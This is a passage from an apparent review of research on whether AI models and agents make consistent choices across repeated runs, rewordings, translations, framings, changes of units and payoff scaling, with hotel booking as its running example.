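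That conclusion suits tasks where different arguments lead to equally good results, such as searching for "Alice" or "alice", but not tasks where the argument is the choice. An agent that books the voco in one run and the Kimpton in the next may use the same tools in the same order and differ only in the hotel's name, in which case Yagubyan's tool measure would score the runs as identical.

The ambiguous tasks come closer to testing preference, because an agent asked to "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" must decide for itself what would be useful. Agents were less consistent on the four tasks of this kind than on the others. Average argument similarity was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on the other tasks, and tool similarity was 0.79, compared with 0.89. Four tasks are too few to establish how general this is, and two different ways of preparing for a meeting may be equally good.

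### Repeating a task in other words

Rabanser and colleagues also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. They scored each agent by dividing its accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording, capping the score at 1. Agents handled tool failures and changed data formats well, but their paraphrase scores varied widely, from 0.66 to 1.00 on GAIA. The agent with the best overall reliability on GAIA scored 0.77, which corresponds to a fall in accuracy from 68.5% to about 53%.

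Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench. The researchers suggest this is because the airline tasks allow only a few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading has limited effect. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may run a completely different web search.

This ratio measures whether paraphrasing makes an agent less accurate, not whether its behaviour stays the same. An agent that solved 60 of 100 tasks in the original wording and a largely different 60 in the paraphrases would score a perfect 1. Some paraphrases also changed the information in the task. In one of the researchers' examples, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The paraphrase names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city.

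### Repeating a choice

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offer a child one treat now or two for waiting. At each of 20 steps, the model answered either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating ended the game with one marshmallow, and waiting through all 20 steps earned two. Because the rules allowed the model to eat at any step, the experiment measures a preference between a small reward now and a larger one later, although the researchers count eating early as a failure.

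Eight models played the game a total of 84,540 times at a temperature of 0.5. The prompt could describe the agent as a child, an adult or a senior, and could say how much it craved marshmallows. Some versions showed the agent what other agents had done, and some required it to question itself before answering. Each model played about 165 times under each of the 64 combinations of these settings.

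About one run in six ended early. More than a third of these early endings came at the first step, so the lapses weren't spread evenly. A small, constant lapse rate could produce a similar total, since an agent that chose to wait 99% of the time at each of 20 steps would reach the end in only 82% of its runs (0.99²⁰). The models also differed greatly. Of the 13,780 early endings whose stated reasons the researchers could classify, 15 came from GPT-4o-mini and 4,545 from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

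A model that eats at the first step may prefer one marshmallow now to two later. A model that waits 15 steps and then eats is harder to explain, because it gets the same single marshmallow it could have had at the start and gives up when the second is closest. In about a fifth of the cases where a model ate early but within the last six steps, it explained its choice by tiredness, boredom or the effort of waiting. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the way people write about self-control, or that the growing step count makes tiredness a natural thing to mention. They don't believe the models were running out of energy.

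The agent's description mattered most. At any given step, the odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for a child as for an adult, and 5.6 times as high for a senior. A model that plays an impatient child by eating the marshmallow is responding to its instructions, so the change isn't inconsistent. The effect for seniors is harder to justify, because nothing in the rules gives an older player less reason to wait. Seeing other agents' choices made almost no difference to the odds of eating, and requiring agents to question themselves raised the odds by 10%.

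The main results combine runs from different prompts. If a model ate early in only some games, the results can't show whether its choices varied under every prompt or were always the same when a given prompt was repeated.

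## Does rewording a decision change the choice?

Rewording a decision changes a model's choice more often than random variation between runs can explain. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked three models for advice on medical, financial, legal and career decisions. Two answers to the same prompt disagreed 7% of the time. When one prompt gave the chance of success and the other gave the matching chance of failure, the answers disagreed 34% of the time.

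A changed choice is a defect only if the new wording adds no relevant information. The table shows six kinds of rewording for the hotel example, from weakest to strongest.

| Change | Example | What it could tell the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Typing and punctuation | "book a good hotel pls" | At most, that the user is in a hurry |
| Synonyms | "reserve a nice hotel" | Little, unless "nice" suggests more comfort than "good" |
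| Translation | The same request in German | Perhaps where the guest lives |
| Gain or loss wording | "80% of guests were satisfied" becomes "20% were not" | Nothing, since each figure implies the other |
| New cover story | The work trip becomes a honeymoon | Often a lot |
| Answer format | "Pick A or B" becomes "Recommend a hotel and explain why" | Nothing about the hotels, but the model can now express doubt |

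### Typos and labels

A typo that a person barely notices can change a model's input considerably. Models process text as tokens, and a misspelling can split a common word into fragments that rarely appeared together in the training data. Capital letters and extra spaces change the tokens too. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making such changes automatically, notes that some of these changes can affect meaning. Dropping an apostrophe turns "it's" into "its", and in some languages an accent distinguishes one word from another.

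Changing the labels on the options gives a model no new information about them. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports that, at the time horizons it used as anchors, most of the 30 models it tested almost always made the same choice when the labels changed from a/b to x/y. Several model families changed their choices more often at horizons between the anchors.

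People react to changes in format too. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians and models recommended treatment based on written case descriptions and on AI-generated conversations and summaries. The clinicians' recommendations changed about 20% more than the models'.

### Synonyms and paraphrases

In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write 200 opinion questions and five paraphrases of each. Five models answered "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at temperature zero. For each question, the researchers calculated the share of paraphrases that received the model's most common answer. DeepSeek Reasoner averaged about 91%, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 90%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored lower.

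These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that chose between yes and no by tossing a coin would average 69%. Alhetelah and Ahmad therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when answers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Claude scored 0.67, Gemini and DeepSeek 0.64, and Llama and GPT-3.5 only 0.31. Kappa can be low even when most answers match, because two answers from a model that says yes 90% of the time will match 82% of the time by chance.

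Some of the paraphrases also changed the question. One original question was whether higher education should be free for students, and one of its paraphrases was whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Rent and food are financial burdens too, so a careful respondent could answer the two differently. A single author checked the paraphrases. Differences in meaning like this one may account for some of the apparent inconsistency.

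Other tests have found that rewording has little effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 rewritten prompts with questions such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first. The models mostly made the same choices despite the rewrites, though the study cautions that other rewordings might change them.

With agents that act over several steps, paraphrasing may leave the general behaviour unchanged but change how often it occurs. In small pilot tests for *Read and Ignore* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B produced documents and other output under every rewording, but the share of runs in which it did so ranged from 30% to 100%. In an education scenario, Qwen2.5 7B said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, in none with one rewording and in all with another.

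de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, tested whether rewording changes how models reason. They gave seven models 19 science, economics and mathematics problems in eight versions. Six versions were meant to preserve the meaning: they paraphrased the problem, reordered its facts, lengthened it, shortened it, or set it in an academic or business context. The seventh was the unchanged original, and the eighth added a contrasting scenario, which the researchers acknowledge can alter the meaning.

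The researchers scored each solution by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, and called a result stable if the score changed by less than 0.05. Across all eight versions, including the unchanged one, between 27.0% and 79.6% of results were stable, depending on the model. Academic and business settings made little difference for most models, but the contrasting scenario lowered every model's average score by between 0.09 and 0.45.

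These problems have correct answers, so the study doesn't measure preferences. Its score can also change when a model reaches the same answer in different words. Each model solved each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the change in scores is random.

### Translation

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgments varied between languages, even though the translations largely kept the original meaning. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that the prompt's language also affected how models responded to the size of the payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

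The language of a request may give the model a clue about the user's country and its institutions. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared moral ratings across nine language conditions. Ratings differed more between languages when a story only hinted at the institutions involved. When the story stated the same content explicitly, the differences shrank to the level found for stories with no institutional content. This fits the idea that models fill gaps with assumptions that depend on the language, which is reasonable if the assumptions are right.

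Most of these tests change the input language and the reasoning language at once, as *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) points out. A model that receives a question in German may also reason in German, so a different answer could come from either change.

### Gain or loss wording

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used four scenarios similar to the disease problem, involving an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, a safe option kept a third of what was at risk, and a gamble kept either everything or nothing. None of the six models reasoned before answering.

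All six models chose the safe option less often when the prompt was worded in terms of losses rather than gains. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it 97% of the time under gain wording and 70% under loss wording. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 84% and 5%. People shift in the same direction, but the size of the models' gap between gain and loss wording depended on the exact sentences. Across the original wording and two paraphrases, the gap varied by 7 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

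Letting the models read extra information about the options usually narrowed the gap. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4 when it could read four information cards, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, so the gap may have narrowed because the models had new reasons to avoid it, not because the wording affected them less.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked seven models whether someone should take a risky step, such as an investment, and had them answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Switching between a "60% chance of success" and a "40% chance of not succeeding" changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. Only 0.63% flipped directly between yes and no. Most changes went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, or from "yes" to "uncertain". These smaller changes can still affect what an agent does, because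 it might buy after a "yes" but ask the user after an "uncertain".

Loss wording made models more cautious in this experiment, but it pushed them towards the gamble in Chandramouli and Gernand's. This is probably because the loss wording here made the risky step look bad (a "40% chance of not succeeding"), while theirs made the safe option look bad ("400 units are lost for certain").

### A vote described in two ways

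In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models from 11 families two descriptions of a life-or-death vote. The personal version says that every living human must choose A or B. You survive if you choose A, but you die if you choose B and fewer than half of people choose B. The group version says that if more than half choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than half choose B, everyone survives. Both versions ask what the model would choose if it were a living person.

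Each model answered each version 20 times at a temperature of 0.1. The models chose option B in 4.3% of answers to the personal version and 68.8% of answers to the group version. Among replies that picked one of the two options, the shares were 4.5% and 76.5%.

Wang and Zhang describe the versions as logically equivalent. The outcomes match except in an exact tie, but each version leaves some outcomes for the reader to infer.

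| Your choice | How people vote | Personal version | Group version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Most choose A | You survive | You survive (implied) |
| A | Most choose B | You survive | Everyone survives |
| B | Most choose A | You die | You die |
| B | Most choose B | You survive (implied) | Everyone survives |
| B | Exact tie | You survive (implied) | Not stated |

An agent that cares only about its own survival should choose A in both versions, because A is safe however the others vote.

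For an agent that also cares about other people, it matters a great deal. Let d be the chance that B loses even with the agent's vote, q the chance that its vote decides the result, and s the number of other B voters it would then save. If the agent values every life equally, it should choose B when:

q × s > d

With eight billion voters, s would be about four billion, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of casting the deciding vote (q) would justify choosing B. But if the agent is confident that almost everyone will choose A, q is practically zero and it should choose A.

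The wording can reasonably affect these estimates, because the other voters presumably read the same description. The personal version presents A as the safe choice, while the group version presents a majority for B as the way for everyone to survive. An agent could therefore expect more people to choose B after reading the group version. Everyone would also survive if everyone chose A, but neither version mentions this.

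The two prompts are therefore equivalent for a purely selfish agent, but not for one that cares about others and is unsure how they will vote. The 64.5-point difference may combine a framing effect with a reasonable change in how the model expects others to vote. Telling the model in both versions how many others were likely to choose B would help separate the two.

### New cover stories

The story used to describe a game can change what an agent ought to do even if the payoffs stay the same. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, compared games described as a business meeting between chief executives with the same games described as a conversation between friends. They read the cooperation rates off charts in a 2024 study by Lorè and Heydari instead of running models themselves. Lorè and Heydari had tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on four games,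 300 times for each combination of model, game and story.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. GPT-4 cooperated in none of its 300 games when the story was about business and in 296 of 300 when it was about friends. Llama 2 cooperated in 10 business games and 274 games between friends, and GPT-3.5 in 26 and 97. Across all models and games, the friends story raised cooperation by an average of 44 percentage points. The paper's main figure is 31 points because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues deliberately reduced every effect by 30% to test whether the conclusion would still hold.

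The friends in the story were also aiming for a compromise, which is close to an instruction to cooperate. Even without that detail, a player may care what a friend earns or expect a friend to cooperate. The models were therefore inconsistent only if they were supposed to maximise their own payoff in both stories.

A milder change of story had less effect in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which took a game about contributing to a shared fund and presented it as a community project. A 70B Llama model gave an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens in the original and 18.8 in the new story. OpenAI's o1-mini gave somewhat more in the new story but still tended to hold back tokens. The new story had only one run, so the comparison is weak.

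Adding numerical payoffs to a realistic story can make models' choices more self-interested. When *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added payoffs to two kinds of game, 14 models chose the self-interested equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often on average, and chose the option with the best total outcome 10.6 points less often. The payoffs may have supplied information, since a story alone can leave the value of each outcome unclear.

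Models' choices also depend on the task they are doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between countries while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. With Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced a statistically significant shift in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing produced a significant shift in 3 of 30, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

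Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices about which country had the higher life expectancy differed significantly in six of ten comparisons between tasks, even though life expectancy doesn't depend on the audience. For a question like which country has "better vibes", a writer might reasonably choose a different country for Reddit than for a school essay.

### A different answer format

A model that answers yes to "do you approve?" should answer no to "do you oppose?" Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this with 20 moral dilemmas and ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 1.35 million prompts. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means answering no to both questions every time. About three quarters of this came from a bias towards the word "no", and the rest came from the order of the options. Huang had fewer usable answers for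 this model than planned, so the exact figure is uncertain.

GPT-5.6-Luna appeared almost unbiased on the same measure, but it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed when Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B. Swapping "approve" for "oppose" had not revealed this bias.

Letting models state a decision in their own words avoided the problem. Two other models classified these answers and agreed on 99.3% of them, and the decisions correlated strongly with numerical ratings that the original models had given separately. Other research on the effect of format is mixed. *GYROval* (2026) describes one study in which multiple-choice answers looked close to random after correction for order and label biases, another in which cultural leanings grew stronger when models could answer freely, and a third that found fairly consistent answers across formats.

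The length of an answer also affects which values a model seems to prefer. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared short and long answers to 1,360 everyday dilemmas. The answers came from five small open models, each tested before and after alignment, the training that adapts a model to human preferences. In one dilemma, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status, a choice between values such as honesty and privacy. Nair and Wang used the short answers to estimate how strongly each model preferred each of 301 values.

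For the long answers, the researchers asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with the most important values first. GPT-4o then identified the values in each argument, and values that tended to appear earlier scored higher. Preferences from short and long answers correlated only weakly, though alignment modestly improved the match. Among the long answers, preferences from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other more closely than either matched preferences from five.

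Part of the mismatch may come from the method. A short answer shows which set of values the model preferred as a whole, while the order of arguments in a long answer may also reflect what reads well. OLMo 7B ranked values inconsistently across several long answers to the same question, and a ranking that noisy can't correlate strongly with any other. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an agent's long explanation of a booking reflects the trade-off that determined it.

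### What decides the size of the effect

Rewording has the largest effect when a model is close to indifferent, as expected from the arithmetic of log-odds. In Huang's tests, models gave very different answers to paired questions when they had no clear leaning, and almost the same answers on dilemmas where they had a firm view.

A small average effect can therefore mean that a model is robust or that the test used easy cases. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini was nearly indifferent on 17 of 18 dilemmas, yet wording barely changed its choices. The average effect was also small for Gemini 3 Flash, but it was nearly indifferent on only three dilemmas. Huang's estimates also suggest that the wording and order of the answers pushed it strongly in opposite directions.

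The effect of rewording also varies by model family. Between the two versions of Wang and Zhang's vote, the share of answers choosing B rose from 0% to 100% for Mistral's models but only from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek's. In Zhang and colleagues' advice experiment, gain or loss wording changed 63% of GPT-4o-mini's answers and 22% of Qwen3-VL-235B's.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes models less sensitive to wording. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 study by Ge and colleagues in which gain or loss wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models. In the vote, the gap between versions was 25 points with reasoning on and 76 with it off, though Wang and Zhang didn't run every model both ways. But the wording of the advice prompts changed 33% of answers from GPT-5, a reasoning model. Huang found that reasoning greatly reduced Sonnet 4.5's bias. In Sonnet 4.6, it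 nearly removed the effect of option order but not the bias towards a particular word. Requesting reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model will do it. On a low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of Huang's calls.

Findings also differ on whether larger models are more stable. De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more robust within a family. Their stability figures for Qwen3 support this, at 79.6% for the 30B model and 69.7% for the 235B model. But the larger gpt-oss model was more stable, with gpt-oss-120b stable in 64.5% of cases and gpt-oss-20b in 27.0%. Alhetelah and Ahmad argue that training matters more than size, but their paper gives a size for only one of its five models. Huang found no ordering of models by size or release date.

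In Trhlik and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and Llama 3.1 8B the least. A model can be steady because it overlooks relevant context, so Llama's lower sensitivity doesn't necessarily make it the better decision maker. GPT-3.5 was the steadiest of the three models in the business and friends games, largely because it seldom cooperated in either.

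## Does a choice survive a change of units or numerical scale?

The numbers in a prompt can change in three ways, and only some of them give an agent a reason to choose differently. Restating a quantity in another unit, such as 90 minutes as 1.5 hours, leaves every fact the same, so it should never change a choice. Rescaling the payoffs in an abstract game, for example by multiplying every score by 100, should also make no difference if the player cares only about the scores. Raising real stakes may rightly change a choice because the outcomes themselves are bigger. A person might accept a coin flip that wins €110 or loses €100 but refuse one that wins €110,000 or loses €100,000, because the larger loss could cost them their home. People also tend to be more patient about larger sums.

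In utility theory, an agent prefers A to B if A has the higher expected utility. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change which is higher, so rescaling shouldn't change the agent's choice.

Changing the scale of the payoffs can change how often a noisy model picks an option without changing which option it prefers. If a model's scores for the options grew in proportion to the payoffs, multiplying the payoffs by ten would multiply the log-odds by ten, and a 70 to 30 preference would become odds of almost 5,000 to 1 for the same option. A switch to the other option is therefore stronger evidence of inconsistency than a change in how often the model picks its favourite.

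### Comparing quantities in different units

A model has to combine a number with its unit to treat 90 minutes and 1.5 hours alike. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested how seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters do this, using questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?"

A model could convert both lengths to centimetres and compare 110 with 120. It could also use two separate clues: which number is bigger, and which unit is bigger. Using logarithms to base 10, the correct comparison adds the two clues together:

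log(110 / 1.2) + log(1 cm / 1 m) = 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

A positive total would mean that 110 cm is longer. The number clue favours 110 cm, because 110 is about 92 times 1.2. The unit clue favours 1.2 m, because a metre is 100 times a centimetre. The unit clue is slightly stronger, so 1.2 m is longer, by about 9%. A model that gave the number clue 2% too much weight would get the answer wrong.

The models made most of their mistakes on close comparisons like this. Qwen3 4B was right almost every time when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, but only 75% to 79% of the time when the larger was less than about 1.6 times the smaller. Accuracy fell in the same way for every model tested, including the largest.

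To find out which clues mattered, Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple formulas to the gap between the probabilities that Qwen3 4B gave the two answers. For close comparisons of metric lengths, the true difference in length explained only 2% of the variation in that gap, while which number was bigger and which unit was bigger together explained 76%.

Sasaki and colleagues then replaced the parts of the model's internal activity that appeared to carry the number clue and the unit clue with the same parts from other questions. The two-clue account correctly predicted the model's answer in 89% of these tests. A rival account, in which the model first puts both lengths on a common scale, correctly predicted 81% of answers when they replaced the corresponding parts. Chance would give 50%. The model evidently also holds some information about the actual lengths, and the researchers don't rule out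 that it sometimes converts exactly.

The problem may persist in larger models that answer immediately, since it was still present at 32 billion parameters. It is less likely to affect a model that reasons first. In sample outputs, a 4B reasoning model often converted the units explicitly. Asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it rewrote the first length as 45.97 mm and answered correctly. A much larger reasoning model should do at least as well. The risk is greater for an agent that skims dozens of listings without working anything out.

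These experiments ask models which quantity is larger, not which option they prefer. Changing 1.5 hours to 90 minutes makes the number 60 times larger and the unit 60 times smaller, so the two clues should cancel. But a model that gave the number too much weight would treat 90 minutes as a longer wait than 1.5 hours, and might pay more to avoid it.

### Multiplying the payoffs in a game

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tests rescaling with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of the same model play suspects in a criminal interrogation for ten rounds, and each tries to keep its own total penalty low. In every round they choose Option A or Option B at the same time. These are the penalties at a scale of 1:

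| Your choice | The other player chooses A | The other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A (defect) | 6 each | 0 for you, 10 for the other |
| B (cooperate) | 10 for you, 0 for the other | 2 each |

The researchers multiplied all four penalties by each of ten scales: 0.01, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000. At the smallest scale the penalties were 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1, and at the largest they were 0, 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000.

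Five models played in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each player's prompt included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and neither player knew which the other had received. The models played ten games for every combination, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 choices. If scale made no difference, each model's cooperation rate would be about the same in every column below.

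| Model | Scale 0.01 | Scale 1 | Scale 1,000 | Lowest rate (scale) | Highest rate (scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 45% | 40% | 37% (0.25) | 45% (1) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 58% | 65% | 44% (0.01) | 68% (5) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 77% | 68% | 68% (1,000) | 87% (0.25) |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 42% | 41% | 40% (100) | 49% (0.1) |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 81% | 87% | 27% (0.01) | 91% (2) |

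Across the ten scales, Grok's cooperation rate varied by 64 percentage points and the other four models' rates by 8 to 24. Chance would produce some variation, but not this much. When the researchers shuffled the scale labels at random, a spread as large as Claude's 8 points, the smallest of the five, came up only about once in 400 shuffles. They also reran Gemini at four of the scales, and its rates were within 4 points of the originals.

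Extra noise at small scales can't explain Grok's result, because noise would pull its cooperation rate towards 50%, not down to 27%. Grok also doesn't seem to have responded steadily to rising stakes. In English, it cooperated almost every time at scales of 10 and 1,000 but only 72% of the time at 100.

The effect was already present on the first move, before either player had seen the other act. Grok's first-move cooperation varied by 76 points across the scales. All five models tended to repeat their own previous choice, so a difference on the first move could persist through the game.

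Averaging the five models hides much of this, because GPT and Grok generally cooperated more as the numbers grew, while Gemini and Qwen generally cooperated less. The average varied by only 15 points and didn't describe any of the models well.

### How scale changed the effect of an instruction

Scale also changed how the models responded to the words "cooperative" and "selfish". The table shows how many percentage points more often a model cooperated when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish. In the first column of results, no penalty was larger than 1.

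| Model | Scales 0.01 and 0.1 | Scales 0.25 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated less when given that instruction, as expected. The effect roughly disappeared for GPT, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told to be selfish.

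The backwards effect may come from an ambiguity in the story, since a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps a partner in crime or one who helps the police. The researchers think Qwen and Grok probably chose the second reading, which would make their behaviour reasonable. Claude's and Gemini's reversals are much harder to justify, because the size of the penalty shouldn't determine whom a cooperative person helps.

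Claude's result also shows that an overall rate can mislead. Its total cooperation rate varied by only 8 percentage points, but the effect of the instruction varied by 43. An operator who tested the instruction with penalties of 2 and 6 could get the opposite behaviour with penalties of 0.2 and 0.6.

### Should rescaling really have had no effect?

The prediction that scale has no effect holds only if the player cares about nothing but the penalties. The researchers acknowledge this, and the crime story gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Staying loyal (choosing B) adds 4 to a player's penalty in that round if the other player chooses A, and 2 if the other chooses B. At a scale of 1,000, it adds 4,000 or 2,000. A player who also attached a fixed value to loyalty could sensibly stay loyal when doing so added 0.02 to the penalty and defect when it added 2,000.

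Such a player would cooperate less as the scale rose. Gemini and Qwen loosely fit that pattern, but GPT and Grok cooperated more. A model might also read the penalties as years in prison. Terms of 2,000 and 10,000 years would then both amount to life, which would change the game at the largest scales. But much of the change occurred at small scales, which this reading can't explain.

A more serious problem is that the Arabic and Chinese translations describe the numbers as penalties but tell the player to maximise its reward. If a model treats the numbers as rewards, option B, which the study counts as cooperation, becomes the selfish choice, and A becomes the cooperative one. B then gives a higher reward whatever the other player does (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), but both players do better if both choose A than if both choose B.

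Cooperation rates in those two languages and comparisons between languages are therefore hard to interpret, but the main finding doesn't depend on them. Between the smallest scale and a scale of 10, Grok's cooperation rose from 14% in English, 46% in French and 26% in Vietnamese to nearly 100% in each. Four of the five models were most sensitive to scale in English.

How the numbers are written might also matter, since models split decimals and whole numbers into different tokens. When the researchers gave Gemini the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two, its cooperation rate changed by about 1 point. Raising the scale from 0.1 to 1, with three decimals both times, changed it by almost 10 points. A trailing zero therefore can't explain the effect in Gemini, though other features of the notation still could.

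The study's main limitation is that the models produced only about two tokens of output per decision, enough for a choice but not for any written reasoning. The results are good evidence about quick choices by these five models, but an agent that first worked out the game's structure might notice that it was the same at every scale.

### Do a model's prices add up?

Dollar amounts allow another test of scale, because a model can put a price on each of two items or name the price gap between them directly. The two methods should agree. If U(x) is the most a user would pay for item x, and p is its listed price, then buying it leaves the user better off by U(x) − p. For a second item y with price q, the amount r that would have to be added to y's price to make the two offers equally attractive is:

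r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay up to $200 for the voco, listed at $148, and up to $300 for the Kimpton, listed at $281. The user would gain $52 from the voco and $19 from the Kimpton, so the Kimpton would have to be $33 cheaper to match it. But when asked directly, the model estimates that the Kimpton could cost $20 more and still be as good a deal. The two estimates are $53 apart, about a quarter of the average room price, and they imply that different hotels are the better deal.

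In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models both kinds of question. They wrote nine short descriptions of users' priorities, three each for flights, apartments and hotels. They asked 300 questions, 15 times each, and averaged the answers.

They then gave every item the dollar value that best fitted all the model's answers for a given user. The table shows the typical error that remained, in dollars and as a share of the average listed price. The last two columns show how many of 48 pairs of offers the two methods disagreed on by more than sampling noise could readily explain, and in how many they clearly favoured different offers.

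| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly rent) | Hotels (per night) | Disagreed | Favoured different offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (5%) | $38 (2%) | $109 (20%) | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2%) | $48 (2%) | $104 (19%) | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4%) | $52 (2%) | $106 (19%) | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3%) | $74 (3%) | $128 (23%) | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (5%) | $142 (6%) | $198 (36%) | 42 | 5 |
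| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5%) | $65 (3%) | $247 (45%) | 20 | 1 |

Chance alone would produce two or three disagreements in 48 pairs, far fewer than even Qwen's 20. Qwen probably had the fewest disagreements because its answers varied more between repeats, which makes a real disagreement harder to detect. Its errors on hotels were the largest of all.

The errors for flights and apartments were small compared with the prices, but these two domains produced 18 of the 19 cases in which the two methods clearly favoured different offers. For Claude, this happened with 5 of 18 pairs of flights. Even a small error can change a purchase when two offers are almost equally attractive. The errors for hotels were much larger but clearly reversed only one choice. The hotel test was also the least realistic. It used only rooms rated 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars and offered each at $100, $550 and $1,000, which produced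 offers few travellers would have a considered view on, such as a half-star room at $1,000 a night.

Splitting a change into smaller steps also made the prices inconsistent. In a separate test of only four cases, the researchers gradually changed an apartment's size or a flight's duration and asked for the price gap at each step. The gaps should add up to the answer for the whole change. For GPT-OSS, the sum differed from the direct answer by an average of 8% of the price with two steps and 36% with sixteen. For GPT-5.5, the difference rose from 6% to 12%. Rounding may be partly responsible, because small errors add up over many steps.

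The formula assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user at every price, which isn't true for someone with a strict budget. People might be no more consistent than models, as the preference reversals in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments suggest. Ford and colleagues didn't give their questions to people, so their results can't show whether models are less consistent than the customers they would act for. The results do show that an agent's purchases may depend on which of the two kinds of price question its developer uses.

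### What models accept for a user's inconvenience

An agent may also have to put a price on the user's time or comfort. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to accept or decline offers on a user's behalf. In one scenario, the user has just arrived for an appointment and can get money back by waiting. In the others, the user can walk to another location, wait longer for food while hungry, or take a painful but harmless electric shock.

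The researchers varied the payment from €0.10 to €1,000 and asked about each offer five times at a temperature of 1. They then estimated the payment at which a model would accept half the time.

| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes for food | Shock at 50% of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
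| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

The models mostly responded sensibly to the size of an offer and began to accept at a fairly sharp threshold, but the price they required differed enormously. Gemini would make the user wait an hour for 20 cents, while Claude required about €11. Gemini and Llama would accept about €1 for a wait of up to five hours. All six models are now old, so these exact prices are weak evidence about current agents.

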